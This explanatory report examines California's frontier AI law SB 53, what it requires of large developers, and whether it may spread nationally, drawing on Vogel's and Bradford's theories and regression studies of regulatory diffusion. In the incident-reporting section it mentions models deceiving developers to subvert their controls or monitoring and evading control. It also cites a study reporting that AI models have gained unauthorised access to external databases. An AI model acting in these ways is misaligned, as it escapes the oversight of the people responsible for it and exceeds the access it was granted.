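# The California effect: can one state's frontier AI law become a national rule?

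## What the California effect is and what California's AI law requires

The California effect is the spread of a large market's strict rules to places that never adopted them, because firms find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to make a second version of their products for places with laxer rules. The political scientist David Vogel named it after California, whose limits on car exhaust changed cars sold far beyond the state. A new case may be the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 29 September 2025. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to a handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models.

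Several commentators have concluded that a law like SB 53 will affect companies' practices outside California. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary, says SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard" because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. *SB 53*, by Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, uses the term "California effect" and compares the law with the state's car emission and consumer privacy rules, which Iwry says became national benchmarks. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) instead calls the law "a model for the nation to follow", meaning one for other governments to copy.

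Suppose a large state bans a dye from breakfast cereal. A manufacturer that sells across the country can drop the dye from every box (uniform compliance), or it can make a dye-free cereal for that state and keep the old recipe elsewhere (split compliance). If it drops the dye everywhere, shoppers in states with no ban also get dye-free cereal, and the rule has spread de facto. If a neighbouring legislature passes the same ban, the rule has spread de jure. The California effect works through the manufacturer's choice, whether or not any legislature follows. In the Delaware effect, governments instead loosen rules to attract or keep firms, as when the state next door relaxes its food law so that the manufacturer will move its plant there. It is named after the small state where many American companies incorporate. When the European Union sets the stricter rule that spreads, the legal scholar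 Anu Bradford calls it the Brussels effect.

Only one of the two reasons in the Brookings commentary describes a California effect in this sense. The cereal maker obeys a distant state's law because it wants to sell to customers there. An AI company headquartered in San Francisco obeys California law partly because of its location, and it could move. Wharton warns that companies might relocate if they find the requirements too burdensome. Whether moving would help them depends on whom the law covers.

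### Which companies and models the law covers

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text the California Legislature enacted, classifies AI developers by the computation used to train their models and by their revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good results). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a rich group still counts as large. Only large frontier developers face the heavier duties and the civil penalties.

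Neither definition depends on where a developer has its offices or customers. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, who need not be in California. Read literally, the duties apply to the developer and its model regardless of location, so a company would not obviously escape them by moving to Texas. How far a state may regulate beyond its borders is a constitutional question.

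The statute creates no register of covered companies, and many developers do not publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps a list of large models that runs to mid-2025. It puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the law's threshold of 10^26, and rates that estimate as high-precision. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but this is speculative, with a plausible range from half the threshold to twice it. Every other figure on the list is below the threshold, and several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Where Epoch AI infers computing power from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

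Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The list is a reasonable guess at which companies are large and near the frontier, but it is less reliable as a guide to which have crossed the law's compute threshold, and it omits xAI, the clearest case of one that has. The number of covered models is more uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) extrapolated from past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a cautious scenario of about 10 and an aggressive one of about 80.

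More recent evidence suggests that some very capable models fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that Anthropic staff confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the statute also counts. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable families, used more.

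A company needs only one model above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations to be a frontier developer, but most of its duties then apply only to its frontier models. SB 53 does not require a safety report for a model below the threshold. This matters for any test of the California effect, because a developer that publishes one anyway may be doing so out of habit, for its customers, or because of the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, for the riskiest models.

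The compute threshold may also change. Only the legislature can update the law's definitions, but from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether it should, based partly on whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### What a covered developer must do

The law's central requirement is that a large frontier developer write a frontier AI framework, post it on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company.

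The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring software or lost jobs.

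The developer decides what its framework promises, but it must comply with those promises, and the state can fine it for breaking them. Most of the law's force comes from this requirement. The developer can also rewrite the promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require advance notice or the state's consent, and it does not forbid weakening the framework. It also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

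A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the developer is below the revenue threshold, the report only has to give a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document commonly published with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

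Other information goes to the authorities and stays out of public view. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours, and the notice goes to whatever authority suits the case, which might be a police force and need not be the emergency office. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

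- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

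This is a high threshold for reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of the law's implementation, that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Under the statute's wording, such an intrusion is reportable only if it also fits one of the four descriptions. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights need not be reported unless someone is harmed.

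Large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

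The whistleblower provisions bind all frontier developers. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. These protections are strong but cover a small group, because a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises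 late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement is not penalized if it was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. For the biggest developers the share is far smaller, so if the law changes what they do, fear of a single fine is probably not the main reason.

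### What the law does not require

SB 53 does not require models to reach a set level of safety. Developers do not need approval before release and do not have to hire an outside auditor. They must disclose how far third parties took part in their assessments, but on a plain reading they could comply by truthfully stating that no third parties took part.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the basic design. They argue that regulating early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to start with a law that generates evidence. They accept that California will have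 to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of them, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert report on which the law is based, so the defense comes partly from someone who helped shape it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

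California has since moved towards audits without requiring any. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws. One sets up a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdown, among other things. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked for amendments to SB 53 that would expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

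### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Several of the missing requirements were in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to Wharton's summary, it would have required safety protocols before training, third-party audits, the ability to shut a model down and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's computing cost. Critics also objected to its new liability for harms and its identity checks on cloud computing customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions but must disclose enough for others to check them. In July Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow that advice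 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the expanded bill "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 with a message that presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What "a national rule" could mean

The least demanding meaning of a national rule is that the same documents exist for everyone. SB 53 nearly guarantees this by itself, because people in any state can read a framework on a public website. A company would struggle to maintain a second version for other states and would gain little from it. But this holds only for the public documents. Incident reports and summaries on internal use go to Californian or other competent authorities, and SB 53 gives no other state a right to see them.

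A stronger claim is that developers run the tests, guard the weights and hold back a release where their frameworks call for it, whichever state the users live in. This is plausible for a company that trains one model and offers it to the whole country, but it is hard to show that California caused it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings agrees that much of the law codifies what they claimed to do already. Conduct that was uniform before the law is not a California effect. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a company added because of SB 53 and then applied everywhere, or a commitment that it wanted to drop but kept because the law had made it harder to drop.

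In the most demanding sense, a national rule would give people in every state the same enforceable rights, and SB 53 does not do that. Ohio's attorney general cannot sue under it. Ordinary Californians cannot either, because only covered employees can bring private claims, and the law leaves unclear whether an employee in an office outside the state could bring one. If California's legislature repealed SB 53, or Congress displaced it, a company in any state could abandon its framework without breaking SB 53. Companies can choose to use the same documents and practices in other states, but a right to enforce them there requires another legislature to act. By AEI's count, New York and Illinois had done so by October 2026.

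## The theory of when one market's rule spreads

Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, argued that under some circumstances trade makes consumer and environmental rules stricter. Many critics of globalisation in the 1990s expected free trade to weaken regulation, because governments would relax rules on pollution, safety and labour to compete for companies that could move their factories anywhere. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, later restated Vogel's argument and reviewed the objections to it.

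### How a firm comes to want a strict rule

In this theory, a foreign manufacturer that wants to sell in a large, rich market with strict rules has to redesign its product. Once it has paid for the redesign, it has two reasons to want the same rule at home. It could sell a single design in both markets, which is cheaper to make in large runs, and its domestic competitors that never exported would have to redesign their products too. So a company that once opposed the rule may lobby its own government to adopt it, alongside the environmental or consumer groups that already wanted it.

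Such an alliance is called "Baptists and bootleggers", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they closed the legal shops. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel writes that businesses and citizens' groups often jointly backed California's environmental policies.

This account combines de facto and de jure spread, which can happen separately. The firm might build one strict product and never lobby, or it might lobby and lose.

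The bootlegger's motive looks weaker for SB 53 than in Vogel's account. Vogel's exporter has rivals who sell only at home and so avoid the foreign rule. A company that can train a frontier model usually sells it online to the whole country, including California, so few of its rivals avoid SB 53 by staying out of the state. Most rivals that do avoid it fall below its thresholds for computing power or revenue, and they would also avoid an identical law in Ohio. A covered developer would therefore gain little over its competitors if Ohio adopted one. It might still want one federal law in place of many state laws, but that law could be weaker than California's.

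Strict rules can also spread without any lobbying. Once producers meet a strict standard in one place, legislators elsewhere know that it is feasible at reasonable cost. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom Vogel and Kagan cite, calls this the demonstration effect. It seems a more likely route for SB 53, since the covered developers have to publish their compliance documents, and any legislator can read them.

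### Rules about products and rules about production

Vogel and Kagan conclude that the California effect is most likely under four conditions:

- The rule concerns the product itself, and not the way a firm makes it.
- The strict market is large relative to the laxer one.
- Changing to the strict rule costs little compared with the value of access to the market.
- A major export market has significantly stricter rules than the exporter's home.

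The political scientist Sebastian Princen compared two trade disputes that show how much the cost of changing matters. The European Community banned fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, and it banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The fur ban led Canada, and to a lesser extent the United States, to tighten their trapping rules. On beef, the United States kept its rules and lost an important export market. The importer was the same in both cases, but adjusting to the fur ban was fairly cheap, while giving up hormones would have been expensive.

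The first condition is the most awkward for SB 53. Fritz Scharpf, another political scientist, pointed out that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the best emission controls, so buyers have no reason to prefer the clean steel and makers have no reason to adopt a foreign country's furnace rules. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, concluded that Vogel's argument fits only "a highly limited subset of environmental laws", which excludes, for example, laws on factory emissions and the protection of forests and wetlands. Jonathan Golub found a similar divide within the European Union. The EU's common standards for products such as cars came close to those of its greenest members, while its standards for production often settled near the lowest level that every member would accept. The product standards rose through EU legislation,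 so market pressure alone does not explain them.

Much of SB 53 concerns production. A customer in Texas cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer protected the model weights or assessed the risks of using the model internally. By Scharpf's reasoning, these parts of the law would not spread easily.

However, an AI developer usually cannot divide its production the way a steelmaker can, by running a clean furnace for one market and a dirty one for another. It trains a model once and serves copies to everyone, so if it secures the weights for its Californian customers, it has secured them for its Texan customers too. The product-process distinction is a useful guide to physical goods because it tends to match whether a firm can produce separately for separate markets. For AI, it is better to ask directly whether a developer can do this. Indivisible production is one of the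 conditions that Anu Bradford added to the theory.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford applied the theory to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and in a shorter article, *Exporting Standards* (2014). She argues that earlier writers recognised the California effect but didn't explain its scope beyond individual examples, and that they concentrated on governments copying one another. In her account, companies often follow EU rules worldwide while other governments keep their own laws and may never formally copy the EU's. This is closer to what commentators expect of SB 53. She holds that five conditions are necessary for a rule to spread this way.

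**Market size.** A market's power over a company depends on how much that company would lose by staying out, so even a large market may have no power over some companies. Bradford's example is an EU directive on recycling old vehicles. It affected Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sell many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American carmakers, which exported almost none there. California has about 12 per cent of the American population. If it provides a similar share of a developer's American revenue, it is a valuable market, but its share of the developer's worldwide revenue would be smaller.

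**Regulatory capacity.** A government needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. Bradford thinks a government can force firms to adjust only if it can impose significant costs on them by shutting them out of its market. Vogel came to a similar view about California. In his later book on the state, he credits its regulatory agencies and investment in research as well as the size of its market, according to Evans (2018) in *Book Review*.

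SB 53 does poorly on this condition. Its fines are small, and it has no routine checks and no procedure for removing a model from the California market. If large developers follow the law anyway, it is probably because compliance costs them little and a public breach would embarrass them.

When several places regulate the same thing, a firm that wants a single version has to follow the strictest rule. Bradford notes that American consumer and environmental rules often set that standard until the 1980s, and that European rules have done so since. If one government is stricter on some points and another on others, a firm that cannot separate its markets may have to meet a combined standard that neither government set. This could well happen to AI developers. For a model between the EU AI Act's threshold for the riskiest models and SB 53's higher one, SB 53 adds almost nothing. For a model above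 both thresholds, SB 53 adds any requirements that the EU does not already impose.

Bradford calls regulatory targets that cannot move away "inelastic". European consumers stay in Europe whatever its food safety rules are, so companies have to meet the rules or give up the customers. Capital is more mobile. Some companies would incorporate elsewhere if the EU taxed them too heavily, and shipowners can register their ships under another country's flag.

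**Production that cannot be divided.** Earlier writers concentrated on economies of scale as the obstacle to dividing production between markets. Bradford gives the example of Dow Chemical, which announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the product. She adds a legal obstacle and a technical one. Two companies cannot legally merge in only one jurisdiction, so when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had approved it. Google had technical difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its global operations to European privacy rules. Bradford warns that technical obstacles may not last, because firms have an incentive to find ways around them.

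One market's rule does not spread when companies can easily vary their products or practices by market. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so that they could sell different versions in different places. A multinational can follow European rules on working hours in Europe and offer shorter holidays elsewhere.

Some duties in SB 53, such as publishing a framework and securing model weights, are very hard to divide by state. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is easier to divide, because a developer could in principle switch it off for users outside California, much as a film distributor changes a disc for another region.

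### Customers stay, but headquarters can move

California can have power over an AI company because the company sells there or because it is based there. Suppose one developer is in Texas with millions of Californian subscribers, and another is in San Francisco with no customers in the state. If both moved their offices to Nevada, the San Francisco developer might escape much of California's power, but the Texan developer would remain just as subject to it because its subscribers would still be in California. Vogel's mechanism applies only to the Texan developer.

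A state's power over a company is vulnerable to the Delaware effect when it depends on where the company is located. Swire describes how New Jersey and then Delaware removed restrictions on corporations. A company could get its charter in either state while doing business elsewhere, so states competed for charters by offering laxer terms. Similarly, he says, northern states were slow to restrict child labour because they feared that factories would move south, where it was still legal. A federal minimum standard eventually solved the problem, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1941.

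Brookings points out that most major AI companies operate in California, but power based on companies' location is weaker than power based on their access to customers, because companies can move. SB 53's definitions ignore location, so a developer that left California would still meet them. If it kept its Californian customers, the state would still have the more durable kind of power over it.

Relocation also seems unlikely while the law costs so little to follow. Vogel and Kagan review a large body of research and report that environmental rules have had little effect on where firms locate. They also cite Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who argue that firms' mobility is most likely to drag rules down when products or key inputs are uniform, differences between places are large, and both the sunk costs and the transaction costs of moving are small. An AI company that left the Bay Area would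 have to persuade its researchers to move or replace them, and it would escape at most a modest set of disclosure duties. Leaving would be more attractive if California added mandatory audits or a licensing system.

The whistleblower provisions are a partial exception, because employees in other states may be unable to sue under them. A developer that moved its safety staff out of California might weaken their legal protection, even if it kept publishing the same documents.

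### The firm's calculation

A firm chooses between uniform and split compliance by comparing their costs. Suppose it sells Q units a year across the United States, a share s of them in California. Meeting California's rule adds c dollars to the cost of each unit. Running a second, laxer version for the other states costs a fixed amount F each year, for example for a separate production line and stock.

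Uniform compliance costs cQ, because every unit meets the rule. Split compliance costs csQ + F, because only the Californian units meet the rule but the firm has to run two versions. Uniform compliance is cheaper when

c(1 − s)Q < F

The left side is the cost of extending the rule to customers in states that do not require it, and the right side is what the firm saves by making only one version.

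Suppose compliance costs $1 per unit (c), a firm sells 100 million units nationwide (Q), and the state accounts for 12% of those sales (s). Complying in the state alone costs $12 million, and extending the rule to the rest of the country costs another $88 million. If a second version costs $20 million to run, the firm keeps two versions and pays $32 million in total instead of $100 million. If a second version costs $200 million, the firm complies everywhere, because keeping two versions would cost $212 million.

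The firm can also stop selling in California. Let m be its profit on each unit before the cost of compliance, and suppose that withdrawing costs nothing beyond the lost sales. The firm leaves when its Californian profit is smaller than the cheaper way of complying:

msQ < the smaller of cQ and csQ + F

If m is $5, California brings in $60 million. When a second version costs $20 million, the firm stays in California and sells two versions, because the total cost of doing so is only $32 million. When a second version costs $200 million, the cheapest way to comply is to change every unit for $100 million, so the firm does better to leave California. Changing every unit would be worthwhile only if the firm earned more than about $8.33 on each unit.

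This result qualifies the usual claim that strict rules spread when firms cannot split their production. Such a firm has to weigh the cost of changing all its production against the profit it earns in one state. If the state is small and the rule is expensive to follow, the firm can leave the state and change nothing elsewhere. A larger market share helps the state because the firm would lose more profit by leaving and would have fewer units outside the state to change.

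SB 53's paperwork barely fits this formula, because its cost does not depend on the number of users. A developer writes one framework however many users it has, and each transparency report covers a model. The extra cost per user, c, is close to zero, so uniform compliance is cheaper at almost any value of F. Leaving California to avoid the paperwork would make little sense. A developer with $500 million in revenue and 12 per cent of its sales in the state would take in about $60 million there, probably far more than it costs to write and update the documents.

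Keeping the promises in a framework may require a developer to delay a profitable release, pay for more testing or block requests that customers would like the model to answer. Some of these costs grow with the number of users, and the formula applies again to those.

The theory also assumes that the government sets the standard. This is only partly true of SB 53, because developers write their own promises and can weaken them. A carmaker that dislikes an exhaust limit can comply everywhere, split its production or leave the market. An AI developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can remove the promise from its framework and drop the safeguard everywhere. It is therefore easier to predict that a developer will have one framework nationwide than to predict how strict that framework will be.

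Courts may make this calculation unnecessary. Read literally, SB 53 imposes its duties wherever a developer's users are. If courts accept that reading, the law itself requires developers to comply nationwide, whatever their market incentives. If courts limit the law to conduct connected with California, each firm's calculation determines whether it also complies elsewhere.

### An earlier application to AI

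The main earlier attempt to apply this theory to AI was *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which examined whether the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would change AI products and laws elsewhere. The paper estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more, based on AI spending, software sales and the EU's share of world output. It also added a condition that Bradford had not discussed, the structure of the industry. A rule is more likely to spread when a few multinational companies dominate a market, as they do in frontier AI, because such companies can divide the fixed costs among many customers and may find it easier to settle on the same response.

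Their version of the firm's calculation is more general than the simple formula. It allows for the possibility that customers outside the strict market value the compliant version more or less than the alternative. A firm chooses uniform compliance when

(R₂ − R₁) + (V₁ − V₂) < D + G

R₁ is the firm's revenue outside the strict market if it sells the compliant version there, and R₂ is its revenue there if it sells a separate, laxer version. V₁ and V₂ are the variable costs of compliance in the two cases. D is the cost of duplicating production, and G is the fixed cost of making the laxer version meet other places' rules. The simple formula is the special case where R₁ = R₂, V₁ − V₂ = c(1 − s)Q, and D + G = F.

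The revenue terms matter for AI. If a safeguard makes a model less useful, R₂ is larger than R₁ and the firm has a reason to sell separate versions. If customers treat compliance as a sign of quality, R₁ may be larger, and the firm may prefer to sell the compliant version everywhere even when duplication is cheap. A hospital in Ohio could reasonably prefer a supplier that publishes its risk assessments, though it is unclear whether many customers read such documents.

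For D, Siegmann and Anderljung emphasise what they call early forking. If compliance requires a change early in development, the firm has to maintain two separate systems from then on. For a frontier model, building a safeguard into training for only one market would be very expensive, because a version without it might need its own training run. Showing a notice at the top of a chat window in only one market costs almost nothing. They therefore expected the EU's simple labelling duties to have only a weak effect abroad, unless customers came to see the labels as a mark of quality.

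They also thought the disclosure duties in another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could spread if the duties did not force companies to reveal especially damaging information. If Google had to publish its full search model, for instance, websites could manipulate their rankings, and Google might keep a separate algorithm for Europe. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, which removes much of their incentive to treat California separately, but the redactions may also make the disclosures that spread less informative.

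Siegmann and Anderljung treat spread as a matter of degree. They cite a study of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that 58 per cent of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. That is substantial but incomplete de facto spread.

For the AI Act, they made several predictions, most of them tentative:

- Companies would probably extend the rules for high-risk products such as medical devices to other countries, and might do so for software that manages workers.
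- Rules for government uses of AI, and for industries that operate within one region, would probably not spread this way.
- Some foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) would probably follow EU rules elsewhere, especially if compliance required changes early in training.
- Other governments would copy parts of the Act. Federal adoption in the United States was much less likely than adoption by states such as California.

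Only a little of this has been tested so far. Siegmann and Anderljung said that the EU might amend the proposal to add duties for general-purpose models, and it did. Their main predictions are about high-risk systems and remain untested because companies do not yet have to comply with the duties for those systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

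California has since passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, as the prediction about American states would suggest, but the law's history gives little support to the idea that it copied the EU. Its immediate sources were a vetoed Californian bill and a report by a Californian expert group. Similar laws can have a common cause, and Siegmann and Anderljung recognized this problem. They noted that if other governments began to require chatbots to identify themselves, an earlier Californian law on bots might have had more influence than the AI Act.

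The prediction about foundation models is the most relevant to SB 53. It is also the hardest to test, because the largest developers now face both European and Californian rules. If one of them strengthens its safeguards for users in Ohio, either law could be the reason, or neither. Evidence for a California effect would have to be a change that SB 53 requires and the AI Act does not, or one whose timing fits only the Californian law.

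## Statistical tests between countries and between states

If Vogel is right, countries that export mainly to strict markets should end up with stricter rules than those that export mainly to lax ones. Researchers have tested this with regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while allowing for other influences. Several comparisons between countries support Vogel, but a comparison between American states showed little sign that they follow California.

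Early studies tested only whether countries that trade more have stricter rules. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) reviewed these studies in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* and found mixed results. Across 48 countries, those more open to trade had stricter limits on lead in petrol, but four studies of the same 24 mostly European countries found that trade had an ambiguous effect or none. Total trade is a poor measure here because it counts exports to a country with no rules the same as exports to a country with strict ones.

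### The trade-weighted regression

Later studies measure whom a country sells to. The researchers score the strictness of each country's rules and then calculate the average score of its export markets, counting bigger customers for more. Call this average the country's exposure. A country that sends 60 per cent of its exports to a market scoring 25, and 40 per cent to one scoring 15, has an exposure of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 15 = 21. The regression then takes this form:

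yᵢ = β Σₖ wᵢₖ yₖ + γxᵢ + uᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score of country i, yₖ is the score of each market k, and wᵢₖ is the weight of that market in country i's exports, so the sum is the exposure. Other influences, such as national income, are in xᵢ, and γ is their effect. The error term uᵢ is what the equation leaves unexplained. Exposure normally comes from an earlier year than yᵢ because a government needs time to react.

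The studies estimate β. If the larger market in the example raises its score by 5 points, the exporter's exposure rises by 3 points. If β is 0.3, the equation predicts that the exporter's own score will rise by 0.9 points.

Researchers choose the weights differently. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, used shares of exports, as in the example. Perkins and Neumayer used the dollar value of car exports, so a country with a large export industry counts as more exposed than one with a small industry and the same customers. Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?*, squared the shares, which gives extra weight to a dominant customer. They studied ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment, and returned to it with more data in Prakash and Potoski (2006),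 *Racing to the Bottom?*

The American study, *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002), examined the cost of states' pollution controls. The table lists its result alongside the international ones. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical country is from the average.

| Outcome | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| National limits on car exhaust, graded 0 to 4 | Up to 147 developing countries in 2008, and up to 151 over 1993–2008 | One standard deviation more exposure raises the odds of a stricter grade by 90.2 per cent (2008 sample) |
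| Labour rights in law, scored 0 to 28.5 | 90 developing countries, 1986–2002 | 0.20 to 0.29 points per point of exposure |
| Labour rights in practice, scored 0 to 27.5 | The same countries and years | 0.07 to 0.13 points per point of exposure, distinguishable from chance only after three years |
| Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate | 59 countries, around 2000 | 28.5 more facilities for a rise of two standard deviations in exposure |
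| Adoption of ISO 14001 | 108 countries over seven years | Trade encourages adoption if the major export markets have adopted |
| Spending on pollution control | American states, 1977–1994 | "At best a minor role" for California |

### What the international studies found

The effect on car standards is large. If a country had a 50 per cent chance of being above a given grade, one standard deviation more exposure would raise that chance to about 66 per cent. This figure comes from comparing countries in 2008, and countries that export many cars differ from the rest in other ways. Perkins and Neumayer therefore also compared each country with itself over 16 years. A country's standard tended to rise the year after its export markets tightened their rules or it sold more to strict markets.

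*Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa 2013) comes closest to an independent replication. It covers 129 countries over about twenty years and also finds a race to the top, among poor countries as well as rich ones. A government may adopt a standard because the countries it exports to have adopted it. Saikawa adds that it may also do so because other countries that export to the same markets have.

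The labour and ISO 14001 results are more surprising, because both concern how firms produce things. Scharpf's reasoning about steel implies that such rules should hardly spread through trade. Greenhill and colleagues attribute the labour result to pressure from buyers and their governments. After a scandal over its suppliers, Nike began to restrict where their materials could come from. Between 1984 and 2000 the United States suspended trade preferences for thirteen countries under a programme that made the preferences conditional on labour rights. Ford and General Motors similarly announced that they would require their main suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates. A buyer who can demand a certificate does not need to be able to tell from the product how it was made. Business customers of an AI developer could make similar demands, whatever their own state's law says.

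Trade was still a modest influence on ISO 14001. In the 2004 study, a rise of two standard deviations in the strictness of a country's own environmental rules went with 142 more certified facilities, five times the figure for trade. The spread of certificates between countries, relative to the average, also widened every year from 1997 to 2000. Trade can move countries towards their customers' practices even while other forces make countries less alike.

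### Why California has less influence in the American study

In his original example, Vogel argued that California led other states on car exhaust. Fredriksson and Millimet tested whether it led on pollution control in general, and found that other states, particularly its immediate neighbours, did not appear to use California as a guide.

Much of this contrast probably comes from what they measured. Spending on pollution control covers factories and power stations as well as products, and Vogel's theory predicts that rules on production will spread little. Their model also relies on yardstick competition, in which voters judge their own government by comparing it with others. It tests whether governments imitate California, and a firm's wish to sell there plays no part in that mechanism.

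Federal law also makes comparisons between states harder to interpret. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that miss national air quality standards must regulate polluters more strictly. Part of what a state's businesses spend on pollution control therefore depends on Congress and local air quality rather than state policy.

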